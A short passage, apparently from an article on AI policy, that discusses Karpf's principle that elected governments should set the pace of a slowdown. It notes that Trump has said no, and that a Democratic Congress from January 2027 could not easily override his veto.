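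Karpf's principle that elected governments should set the pace may disappoint people who want a slowdown, because for now the decision in the United States is Trump's, and he has said no. That could change, because Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. But Trump could veto any bill they passed, and they would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.
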